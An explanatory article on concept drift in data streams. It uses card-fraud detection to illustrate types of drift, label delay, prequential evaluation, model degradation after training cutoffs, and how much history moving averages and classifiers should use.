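# Concept drift in streaming learning and the use of historical baselines

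## What is concept drift in a data stream?

Concept drift is change over time in the process that generates a data stream. A machine learning model learns the patterns in its training data, so its predictions can become less accurate when those patterns change. This problem occurs in spam filtering, credit scoring, demand forecasting and industrial equipment monitoring. Most remedies involve some comparison with the past, such as comparing this week's error rate with last month's.

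Card fraud is a good running example because shoppers' habits change and fraudsters design new attacks. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described a fraud system modelled on their industrial partner's and studied more than 75 million online payments made over three years. In the system, hand-written rules first block plainly fraudulent payments. A classifier, a model that assigns each example to a category, then estimates how likely each authorised payment is to be fraudulent. Investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards. As habits and attacks change, a classifier trained on last year's payments is applied to a different mix this year.

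### Streams, concepts and drift

A data stream is a sequence of examples that reaches a learning system in order, with no fixed end. For the fraud classifier, each example is one payment, with an input X and a label Y. X holds the amount, the time, the merchant and summaries such as the cardholder's average weekly spending, and Y is either "fraudulent" or "genuine". Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, point out that such a system receives two streams, one of inputs that need predictions and one of inputs with their correct labels, for training. The second stream runs at least one step behind the first, because a prediction is useful only before the label arrives.

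A concept is the joint distribution P(X,Y) that generates the data at a given time, that is, the probability of every combination of input and label. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution P(X,Y), so that P_t(X,Y) differs from P_u(X,Y) for two times t and u. For a bank checking payments for fraud, P(X) describes which payments come in, and P(Y|X) describes how likely a payment with given features is to be fraudulent. The bank sees only payments drawn from P(X,Y) and has to estimate the distribution from them, which is why Read and Žliobaitė regard whether drift has occurred as partly subjective.

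### Which part of the distribution changes

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day and looks at a single feature, whether the merchant is abroad. On an ordinary day, 10,000 payments go abroad, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 90,000 are domestic, of which 90 are fraudulent. The table shows this starting point and three ways it might change.

| Situation | Payments abroad | Fraud rate abroad | Fraud rate at home | Total frauds |
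|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting concept | 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.10% | 290 |
| More customers travel | 20,000 | 2.0% | 0.10% | 480 |
| Fraudsters move to domestic shops | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.27% | 290 |
| Fraud doubles, methods stay the same | 10,171 | 3.9% | 0.20% | 580 |

When more customers travel, foreign payments become more common, but each one is as risky as before. This is virtual drift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not.

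When the fraudsters move to domestic shops, P(Y|X) changes, which is real drift. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) calls a classifier a "static model" if nobody updates it after such a change. In that paper's notation, the model keeps estimating the old P_t(Y|X) when the truth has become P_{t+1}(Y|X). In the table, the number of payments abroad and the total number of frauds stay the same, so the bank could not detect the change from either count and would have to match labels to inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites benchmark results in which detectors that work without labels could not find a change in P(Y|X) unless the inputs also shifted.

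A change in label frequencies, P(Y), is harder to place. Frauds rise from 290 to 480 when customers travel more, although no kind of payment has become riskier. In the last row, by contrast, the frauds look just like the old ones and there are twice as many. Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

If P(X|Y) stays fixed and P(fraud) doubles, the probability that a foreign payment is fraudulent rises from 2% to about 3.9%. This is real drift by the definition above, even though no fraudster has changed method. By itself, a rise in the number of frauds is therefore weak evidence about which factor has changed.

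*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same distinctions with a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. If the site hires a new editor with a different writing style, the inputs change but articles about dwellings remain relevant to this reader. If a crisis brings more articles about dwellings and fewer about holiday homes, the label frequencies change. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and articles about dwellings stop being relevant, even if the articles themselves don't change, and only this last case is real drift.

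Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Statisticians use "covariate shift" for what stream researchers call virtual drift, and "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) the same. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, note that some researchers call all of these dataset shift and reserve "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Gama and colleagues found several conflicting meanings of "virtual drift" in the literature. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift through P(X|Y) instead of P(Y|X). Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define real drift as a change in P(Y|X), yet they give holiday spending as an example of real drift and new fraud tactics as an example of virtual drift. The reverse fits their definitions better, because holidays mostly change which payments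 arrive, while a new tactic changes which payments are fraudulent.

### How the change unfolds over time

Drift also varies in its timing. In abrupt drift, one concept replaces another at a single point. Gama and colleagues give the example of a factory that replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. The bank might see abrupt drift the morning after criminals obtain a large batch of stolen card numbers. In incremental drift, the concept passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of fraud shifting slowly from simple card theft towards virtual cards and bots.

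In gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate, and the new one appears more and more often. A reader of property news, for instance, may drift towards holiday homes but still go back to flats for a while. One formulation draws each example from the new concept with probability a_t and from the old one with probability 1 − a_t, where a_t rises from 0 to 1. During this transition, an old model remains right about part of the stream. In incremental drift, by contrast, there may be a period in which neither the old concept nor the final one describes any of the examples.

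In recurring drift, a concept that appeared earlier in the stream returns, so a model trained on it may be useful again.

A single strange payment is an outlier, and the model should not adapt to it. But the first payment after an abrupt drift can look just as strange, and only later payments can show whether the change persists. Real streams also mix these patterns. Gama and colleagues observed that many methods nonetheless assume changes are sudden and never recur, and Read and Žliobaitė complain that the literature contains very little evidence about which kinds of drift occur in practice. The four types are best used as terms for describing changes, since nobody has shown how common each one is.

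Authors disagree about whether seasonal change counts as concept drift. Read and Žliobaitė require drift to be unforeseeable, so they count hotter summers and colder winters that recur every year as part of the concept. Khan and Sadaoui list the rise in purchases at holiday time as recurring drift. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, also includes seasonality within concept drift. Gama and colleagues take an intermediate position, in which change is generally unpredictable but particular changes can be known ahead of time.

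Much of the disagreement depends on what X contains. If the bank gives its classifier the date, a rise in foreign payments every August can be part of one stable concept, whereas without the date the same rise looks like a change in P(X). A detector without the date cannot distinguish predictable changes from unpredictable ones, so the broader usage, which counts any change in P(X,Y) over time as drift, is more convenient for studying detectors. The narrower usage is still a useful reminder that people can often build a foreseeable change into the model instead of having to detect it.

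### Drift and temporal dependence

Neighbouring examples in a stream often resemble each other even when the concept is fixed, a property called temporal dependence. Formally, knowing an earlier value changes the probability of a later one, for instance P(Y_t | Y_{t−1}) ≠ P(Y_t).

Frauds on a stolen card tend to arrive in bursts. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) found that after the first fraudulent payment, more than 90% of accounts had at least one further payment within a day, and about 66% had four or more. Many of these followed very quickly, which agrees with the experts' view that fraudsters use a card repeatedly in the short time before somebody blocks it. A burst on one card doesn't mean that the rules of fraud have changed, because the same rules produced last month's bursts.

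Dependence of this kind can look like drift. Suppose each label in a stream is 0 or 1 and repeats the previous label with probability 0.9. The process never changes, and in the long run half the labels are 1. But runs last ten steps on average, so the mean of the last ten labels swings between values near 0 and values near 1. Even over 100 labels, the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.05 if the labels were independent. Someone who assumed independence would therefore often mistake these swings for drift.

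Dependence can also help a predictor. In that stream, a no-change classifier, which repeats the last label, is right 90% of the time. Read and Žliobaitė recommend adding recent values to the input so the model can learn from the dependence directly. They name the Electricity dataset, which researchers often use to test stream methods, as an obvious case of dependence in both inputs and labels.

### Testing a model on a stream

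The usual way to test a classifier on a fixed dataset is cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data at random into training and test sets. On a stream, this would mix up the order of events, so a model could train on payments from June and then be tested on payments from May. A separate test set is also hard to choose because nobody knows for sure which examples belong to the current concept.

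Prequential evaluation avoids both problems by testing a model on each new example before training it on that example. Gama and colleagues describe the cycle in three steps. The model predicts a label for the new input; when the true label arrives, the system computes the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was; then it may use the example to update the model. Every example serves for testing and afterwards for training, and the model never faces a test example that it has already studied. If f(ŷ_t, y_t) is the loss at step t, the prequential error after n examples is

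(1/n) Σ f(ŷ_t, y_t), with t running from 1 to n.

An average over the whole stream reacts slowly to change. Suppose 40% of the bank's first 10,000 alerts are false alarms, and then a new pattern of holiday shopping makes 80% of the next 500 false. The overall figure rises only to about 42%. A moving average, which is the mean of the last n values recomputed as each new value arrives, would show the full 80% if n were 500. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also tracks recent values but has no sharp cut-off, because each value's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step of age. With a factor of 0.99, a value from 100 steps ago has about 37% of the weight of the newest one.

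The choice of loss also matters. If 290 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a classifier that labels every payment genuine is 99.71% accurate but detects no fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count the frauds among the few alerts that investigators have time to check.

Prequential evaluation tests a model once, on one ordering of the data, and a single average can hide that the model did very well in the first half of a stream and badly in the second. As a partial remedy, Gama and colleagues mention repeating the test on partly shuffled copies of the stream that keep neighbouring examples close together.

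### Label delay

The cycle of predicting, scoring and updating works smoothly only if true labels arrive promptly. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer, and it is long in card fraud detection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe two sources of labels. Investigators quickly supply a small number by calling cardholders about the riskiest payments. Nearly all the rest arrive much later, after perhaps a month, because the bank waits to see whether customers dispute the charges and then assumes undisputed payments are genuine.

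Nguyen and colleagues measured part of this delay in a working system. The bank had blocked about 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud on the card, and 30% within a day. Most of the others took up to a week or ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives a longer delay for fraud labels, 30 to 180 days, and a delay of 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender has to wait for the loan to mature.

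Applications also differ in how quickly they need a decision. Žliobaitė's overview *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) contrasts card fraud, where the decision has to be quick, with credit evaluation, where it can take a few days. The lender also waits far longer to learn whether the decision was right.

Because labels arrive late, every error rate describes past performance. With a lag of 30 days, the bank cannot finish calculating the error rate for payments made on 1 March until 31 March. If a real drift began on 2 March, the bank may have used an outdated model for most of the month. The quick labels do not fully solve this, because they come from payments that the classifier flagged as suspicious, which are an unrepresentative sample. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder miss enters the training data as a genuine payment.

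Dal Pozzolo and colleagues criticise most earlier fraud research for assuming that labels arrive regularly, for example every day. Read and Žliobaitė go further and argue that prompt, automatic and reliable labels exist only in forecasting, where the true value becomes known as time passes. For example, a shop that predicts tomorrow's food sales will know the actual sales tomorrow. Their argument applies to much of the literature, since many methods for handling drift rely on monitoring a model's errors, which requires labels.

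### From 1986 to the present surveys

According to Lu and colleagues, the idea of concept drift goes back to a 1986 paper in which Schlimmer and Granger pointed out that data that are noise at one time may become information at another. Ten years later, Widmer and Kubat published FLORA3, which Gama and colleagues describe as the first adaptive technique for concepts that may come back, so the idea that old knowledge might be worth storing is nearly as old as the field. Around 2000, Domingos and Hulten introduced decision trees that could learn from fast streams, and a version for changing streams followed in 2001.

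By then researchers in different areas were developing similar methods under different names. Gama and colleagues tried to unify them in a 2014 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, which concentrated on real drift and on methods that learn from feedback about their predictions. A 2018 review by Lu and colleagues covered more than 130 papers and gave more space to changes in P(X). It also treated understanding a drift as a separate task, which involves finding when the drift happened, how severe it was and which part of the data it affected. By 2025 reviewers were grouping drift with related problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases what a model learned earlier.

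Read and Žliobaitė counted roughly 20,000 papers in five years with classification and data streams in the title, and they argue that many of the methods have never been tested on a realistic stream. Some popular test datasets have no natural time order, and their "drift" comes from how someone arranged the rows. Researchers are still working on better tests. For example, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating drift detectors.

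### Four uses of a historical baseline

A historical baseline is any summary of the past that is used for comparison with the present. It may be an average, a stored sample of payments, an old model or an old score. Baselines serve four different purposes, and a baseline that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another.

The most familiar use of a historical baseline is detecting change. A drift detector raises an alarm when recent data or errors differ enough from the baseline. The past data it uses for comparison is called the reference window. The bank might compare the false-alarm rate of the last 500 alerts with the rate over the last 10,000. Gama and colleagues explain that the two lengths work together because the short window reacts quickly and the long one is steadier.

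The bank can also use old payments and old classifiers to adapt to drift. Once it suspects a drift, it has to decide which old payments to keep in the training data. It may store last December's classifier and reuse it when December's shopping patterns return.

A baseline may be a simple predictor that a more elaborate method should beat. In forecasting, Gama and colleagues recommend comparing any adaptive method with a moving average, or with a forecast that tomorrow will be the same as today. The equivalent for classification is the no-change classifier, which predicts that the next label will be the same as the last one. If an elaborate method does no better than these baselines, its ability to track drift has no practical benefit.

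The remaining use is in benchmarking, where researchers compare models by their scores on shared tests. Both the models and the tests change over time, so a score of 80 on this year's test may not mean the same as an 80 on an older one. An anchor set, a group of test items kept unchanged, provides a fixed basis for comparing scores from different dates. Dynaboard, a platform for evaluating language models, has the related aim of keeping models comparable as its operators add tests and metrics. It does not monitor data streams or detect drift in them.

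## Why do models trained on old data get worse?

The bank's classifier applies the same rule to every payment until somebody retrains it, so any lasting rise in its error rate must come from drift. How much the error rate rises depends on how far the distribution has moved and whether it has moved towards cases that the rule gets wrong.

### A limit on the damage

Call the fixed model h, the old distribution P and the new one Q. Let the loss ℓ lie between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss, which under the old distribution is

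R_P(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P(x,y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and label. R_Q(h) is the same sum with Q in place of P, so the change in risk is

R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) [Q(x,y) − P(x,y)]

The worst case is a loss of 1 on every pair that has become more common and 0 on every pair that has become rarer. The sum then equals the total amount of probability that has moved, which is called the total variation distance:

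TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x,y) − Q(x,y)|

The factor of ½ corrects for double counting, since the sum includes each bit of probability once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on an improvement, so

|R_Q(h) − R_P(h)| ≤ TV(P,Q)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses it to measure the magnitude of a drift.

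The actual change in error rate can be much smaller than this cap, as in the bank example from the previous section. When more customers travel, 10,000 of the 100,000 daily payments move from home to abroad, so the distance is 0.10 and no classifier's error rate can change by more than 10 percentage points. The error rate of a classifier that labels every payment genuine rises from 0.29% to 0.48%, a change of 0.19 percentage points.

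When the fraudsters move to domestic shops, 150 frauds shift from foreign to domestic payments and 150 genuine payments shift the other way. The distance is only 0.003. The error rate of a crude classifier that flags every foreign payment rises from 9.89% to 10.19%, the maximum the bound allows. That increase is small, but the classifier now catches only 50 of the 290 frauds, down from 200. The bound covers the average loss over all payments, and frauds are too rare to affect that average much. A bank that cares about missed frauds should apply the bound to the distribution of frauds alone, where the distance is 0.52.

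The bound also becomes less informative as the number of features grows. Webb and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces total variation distance, and they warn that small differences across many features can push it close to 1. Suppose each of 400 independent yes-or-no features goes from a 50% chance of "yes" to a 60% chance. The distance for any one feature is 0.1, but for all 400 together it is about 0.96, so the bound would allow the error to change by up to about 96 percentage points.

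### When the boundary moves

In one case with a simple formula, a model loses as much accuracy as the bound allows. The model has two independent inputs, x0 and x1, each with a standard normal distribution. Under the old concept, the label is 1 when x0 + x1 is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and the model has learned this rule perfectly. Then the boundary moves from x0 + x1 = 0 to x0 + x1 = b, for some positive b, while the input distribution stays the same. The model is now wrong between the two lines, where it still predicts 1 but the correct label is now 0.

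The sum of the two inputs is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the new error rate is

Φ(b/√2) − 0.5

The model's error rate is about 0.14 at b = 0.5, 0.26 at b = 1, 0.42 at b = 2 and nearly 0.5 at b = 4. The first unit of movement adds 26 percentage points and the fourth adds about 1.5, because few points lie that far out. At b = 4 only 0.2% of the points still have label 1, but the model still assigns it to half of them. A rule that always predicted 0 would be right 99.8% of the time.

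This is real drift with no virtual drift. For the opposite case, suppose the boundary stays at 0, but the mean of x0 rises to 3 and the mean of x1 falls to −3. The total variation distance is about 0.97, but the model still makes no mistakes because its rule is correct for every possible input. A monitor on the inputs would raise an alarm over a harmless change. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, give this as the main weakness of detectors that compare data distributions without measuring errors.

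Boundaries often move because of something missing from the inputs, which Bayram and colleagues call hidden context. Their example is a system that predicts temperature from place and date alone. As the climate warms, the temperature for the same place and date changes, and nothing in the inputs explains the change.

### When only the inputs move

Virtual drift did no harm in that example because the model was correct for every input. Most models are approximations that fit well where the training data were dense, so they can become less accurate when virtual drift moves new data to regions where the training data were sparse.

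A model can get worse when its inputs shift, even if the true relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Suppose that relation is y = x², and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.07. No straight line matches the curve, so the best one depends on where the inputs lie. If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, the same line has an error of about 1.16, more than 15 times as large. Refitting on the new range gives y = 3x − 13/6 and brings the error back to 0.07.

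A more flexible model could follow the curve, but only where it had examples to learn from. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates virtual drift with a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Rain and snow don't change what counts as a car, but the detector wasn't trained on pictures that show them. Some methods can't extrapolate at all. A standard random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can't forecast a share price higher than the highest in its training data, even if the relationship between today's price and tomorrow's stays the same.

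### How much do models lose in practice?

If a model scores worse on new data, it may be out of date, or the new data may be harder for any model. Let h_P be the model trained on old data and h_Q a similar model trained on new data. Then

R_Q(h_P) − R_P(h_P) = [R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q)] + [R_Q(h_Q) − R_P(h_P)]

The change in a model's loss over time has two parts. The first is staleness, the loss that fresh training data would have avoided. The second is the change in how hard the data is to predict. Retraining can remove only staleness, and many published figures combine the two.

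In the broadest survey of ordinary models, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets of hospital delays, flight delays, share prices and weather. For each of the 128 combinations of method and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date, tested it on data from a random later time, and divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training. They report that models degraded in 91% of the combinations, but they give no threshold for what counts as degradation, so the figure could include many small losses.

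The errors of some models of patient traffic and weather barely changed for several years, even though the patient data drifted downwards and the weather data had strong seasons. On the same weather data, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a distinct phenomenon that drift can trigger but does not entirely explain. Two models can indeed respond very differently to the same drift, but the expected error of a fixed model cannot change unless P(X,Y) changes. Their datasets had no abrupt changes in the target, but they could still have had slow or seasonal drift, or changes in how the inputs relate to the target.

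Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured larger drops in performance in *Wild-Time*. They trained models on data from earlier years and compared scores on held-out examples from those years with scores on examples from later years.

| Task | Score in training years | Score in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
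| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are percentages correct, except for predictions of deaths in hospital, which use a ranking score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average loss is 11.5 points. The time gaps differ greatly. The satellite model was tested on images from the two years after its training data ended, while the yearbook model was trained on photos taken before 1970 and tested on four decades of later ones. The yearbook model's losses did not grow steadily, since it did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

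These results can't show how often models degrade, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They describe two that they left out. For predicting rainfall classes, a model trained on data up to April was 46.1% accurate from May to August, against 47.6% for a model trained on data from all the months, so staleness lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. For predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the same comparison gave a correlation with the true values of 0.36 against 0.72. That drop was severe, but too sudden for a benchmark of gradual change.

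Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, isolated the effect of old training data in TabReD, a benchmark of industrial data tables. They kept the test data and the validation data, which is used to choose between versions of a model, the same and moved the training data forward to end right where the test period began. Performance improved by 1.62% on average across three neural methods. The largest gain, 2.19%, went to a method that predicts from the most similar stored examples, which makes sense because it uses old examples directly in its predictions. Cai and Ye also found a smaller loss when the validation data was much closer in time to the training data than the test data was. Choosing a model on such validation data favours versions that suit the past. Both effects are modest compared with the figures from *Wild-Time*, and whether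 removing them justifies retraining depends on the application.

### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a model predicts text written after its cutoff. They trained two copies of a model on equal amounts of text and tested both on documents from 2018 and 2019. One copy's training text ended in September 2017, while the control's included text from the test period. They compared the copies' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

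The older copy's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap widened month by month. The increase was largest for proper nouns and numbers, and performance worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. The older copy's perplexity was about 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 overall. A model with 60% more parameters did better than the older copy throughout but got worse just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model was outperforming it.

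Models trained on older data did not do worse on every task. Lazaridou and colleagues also gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. Models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the answers were in the articles. When models were asked who held a government post in 2019 and were given no article, accuracy fell substantially as the training text got older.

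Later, larger-scale work confirms that how much a model ages depends on the subject. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, divided more than a decade of web text into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. In one experiment, they trained models from scratch with cutoffs about two years apart, tested each on text from after its cutoff, and compared the results with those of a July 2024 model. The older models' perplexity was about 22% higher on documentation for PyTorch, a young and fast-changing programming library; 16% higher on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow; and less than 2% higher on documentation for NumPy, a much older library. On answers about mathematics, the older models did slightly better than the 2024 one. The older models had also trained on less text, which explains part of the gap but not why it disappears for mathematics.

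Li and colleagues also ran 22 standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which do not change over time. A model trained only on text from May 2013 scored 48.5. The July 2024 model, trained with eleven years of newer text and twice as much text overall, scored 50.6.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum trained a separate small model on each year of web text in three collections. They subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year from each model's loss, to remove differences in difficulty between test years. The remaining loss grew smoothly with the distance between training year and test year. It was greater when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older, probably because new text still discusses old events but old text cannot contain new names. Some of the drift came from how the text was collected.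 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less accurate on newer medical guidelines among those currently in force, and that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line with the guideline's year, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. One plausible explanation is that people keep writing about a guideline for years after its publication, so the training text contains little about recent ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built from dated news events, reports that one model can have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, and that the cutoff a company declares can be months or years away from the measured one.

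Models trained on old data can make many more errors when the task depends on recent facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can tell real citations from invented ones. For papers from 2024 and 2025, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected genuine citations 35 to 62 percentage points more often than for earlier papers. Other models reacted differently, and a second Gemini model with a similar cutoff did not show the sharp rise, a difference that *HALLMARK* attributes to later stages of its training. Access to recent documents helps but may not be enough. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), models answered forecasting questions drawn from daily news, and their accuracy declined over time even when they could consult recent articles.

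A model's accuracy may drop after its training cutoff because it had an unfair advantage on older material it memorised, not because it handles new material badly. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two kinds of question based on the same dated mathematics and physics papers. In the first, models solved multi-step reasoning problems that another language model had written from the papers' theorems. Eight models showed no decline on these after their cutoffs, and average accuracy rose by 2.2 points. In the second, models filled in words removed from the papers' abstracts. Most models did worse on these after their cutoffs, by about 4 to 5 points for three older models and 1 to 2 points for three newer ones. The papers were equally new in both tests, so the decline depended on whether remembering the exact wording helped.

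A model's scores can vary with the date of the test material even when all of that material predates the model's training cutoff. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on more recent articles in a test about news from 2007 to 2020. All of that news is years older than the models, so the improvement is due to the questions or the mix of training text, not the time since training.

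### When a model changes its own data

In the examples so far, the new distribution Q would have been the same whichever model people used. But Q often depends on the model, because decisions based on its predictions can change the data that arrive next. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model may be tested or retrained on data it helped to create.

The bank's fraudsters may have moved to domestic shops because the classifier flagged foreign payments. Before the move, a foreign payment was 20 times as likely to be fraudulent as a domestic one, and afterwards only about twice as likely. If the bank retrains on the new data, the classifier will treat foreign payments as much safer than before, and the fraudsters will have a reason to go back to them. The bank's own updates would then cause recurring drift.

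Language models may be changing their future training data in a similar way. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of machine-written text over two collections of web pages. The estimated share of such text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of four phrases typical of it, including "rich tapestry". Other changes in the web text began well before 2022, so machine-written text can account for only part of the drift. The result doesn't show whether models trained on these pages get worse.

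Some feedback loops hide a model's mistakes. Suppose a lender trains a model during a recession, when 20% of self-employed borrowers default, and the model therefore rejects all self-employed applicants. The economy recovers, and their true default rate falls to 5%. The lender never finds out, because it has made no loans to them and so has no new outcomes to learn from. Retraining on recent loans will not correct the estimate, and the error rate on approved loans will look normal. To discover the change, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it normally rejects and accept that some of them will default.

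## How much history should an average or a model use?

A longer history reduces noise but includes more outdated data. The bank faces this trade-off whether it is averaging recent payments or retraining its classifier on them. When the true average drifts steadily, a simple formula gives the best length of history, and the results for classifiers have much the same form.

### A moving average under steady drift

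Suppose the bank tracks the average size of a payment, and the true average μ_t rises by a fixed amount δ each day. On day t the bank observes x_t = μ_t + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent from day to day. The bank estimates today's true average as the mean of the last n daily figures, including today's.

Averaging n independent values divides the noise variance by n, so the estimate has variance σ²/n. The n figures are on average (n − 1)/2 days old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by δ(n − 1)/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

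E(n) = σ²/n + δ²(n − 1)²/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives n²(n − 1) = 2σ²/δ². Unless n is very small, n − 1 is close to n, so the best length is about

n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

If the daily noise has a standard deviation of £1 and the true average rises by 1p a day, then σ = 1, δ = 0.01 and the best n is about 27.

| Days averaged | Variance | Squared lag | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
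| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 45p |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 28p |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.054 | 23p |
| 54 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 30p |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 1.0 | £1.00 |

The 200-day average has almost no noise, but it is about £1 too low, which makes it no better than using today's figure alone.

The bank is unlikely to know δ, but a moderately wrong guess does little harm. If it guesses twice the true δ, it will average 17 days, and if it guesses half, 43. Either way, the squared error rises by only 20 to 25%. The best window shrinks as δ^(−2/3) and the typical error grows as δ^(1/3), so drift that is eight times as fast cuts the best window to a quarter of its length and doubles the typical error.

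Two of the assumptions often fail. Noise may carry over from one day to the next. In the earlier example of labels that repeat 90% of the time, dependence multiplies the variance of a long average by nine. The same dependence in the daily noise would roughly double the best window. Data may also arrive late, as fraud labels do. With a delay of 30 days, the lag becomes δ(30 + (n − 1)/2), the best window falls to about 16 days and the squared error rises to 0.20. The delay favours a shorter window because the error depends on the square of the lag, so each extra day adds more error when the lag is already large.

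### Exponential weights

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps a single baseline B and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

B_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)B_(t−1)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. After repeated updates, a value from k days ago has weight λ(1 − λ)^k. The squares of these weights sum to λ/(2 − λ), so the long-run variance is σ²λ/(2 − λ). The weighted average age of the data is (1 − λ)/λ days, so the lag is δ(1 − λ)/λ.

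If λ = 2/(n + 1), the EWMA has variance σ²/n and lag δ(n − 1)/2, the same as a moving average over n values. Under steady drift, the two methods therefore have the same expected squared error. A 27-day window corresponds to λ = 1/14, and an EWMA whose weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 a day corresponds to a window of 199 days. The practical difference is that the EWMA needs one stored number, while the moving average needs the last n values.

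The two respond differently to an abrupt change, however. Suppose the true average payment jumps by £5 and stays there. Ignoring noise, the 27-day moving average is still £2.41 too low after 14 days, but its error is zero after 27 days, when every old value has left the window. The matching EWMA is only £1.77 too low after 14 days because it puts more weight on the newest values. Its old values never lose all their weight, so it is still 68p too low after 27 days and 9p too low after 54. Even so, its squared errors from the jump add up to about a quarter less than the moving average's over the whole recovery.

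A single unusual day also affects the two averages differently. Its weight in the EWMA starts at 1/14, nearly twice its weight in the moving average, and then shrinks gradually. In the moving average, its weight stays at 1/27 for 27 days and then drops to zero, so the average jumps on a day when nothing unusual happened.

### How much drift can a classifier tolerate?

A classifier needs more history than a single average because it has more to learn. Learning theorists measure how much more with the VC dimension d of the class of rules the learner chooses from. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. For linear classifiers with k features, it is k + 1.

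Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied real drift without virtual drift. They assumed that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that, at each step, some rule in the class labels every input correctly. From one step to the next, the correct rule may change its answer on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. Their learner looks only at the most recent examples, about (d/ε) log(1/ε) of them, and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Its probability of error stays below ε as long as Δ is at most a constant times

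ε² / (d ln(1/ε))

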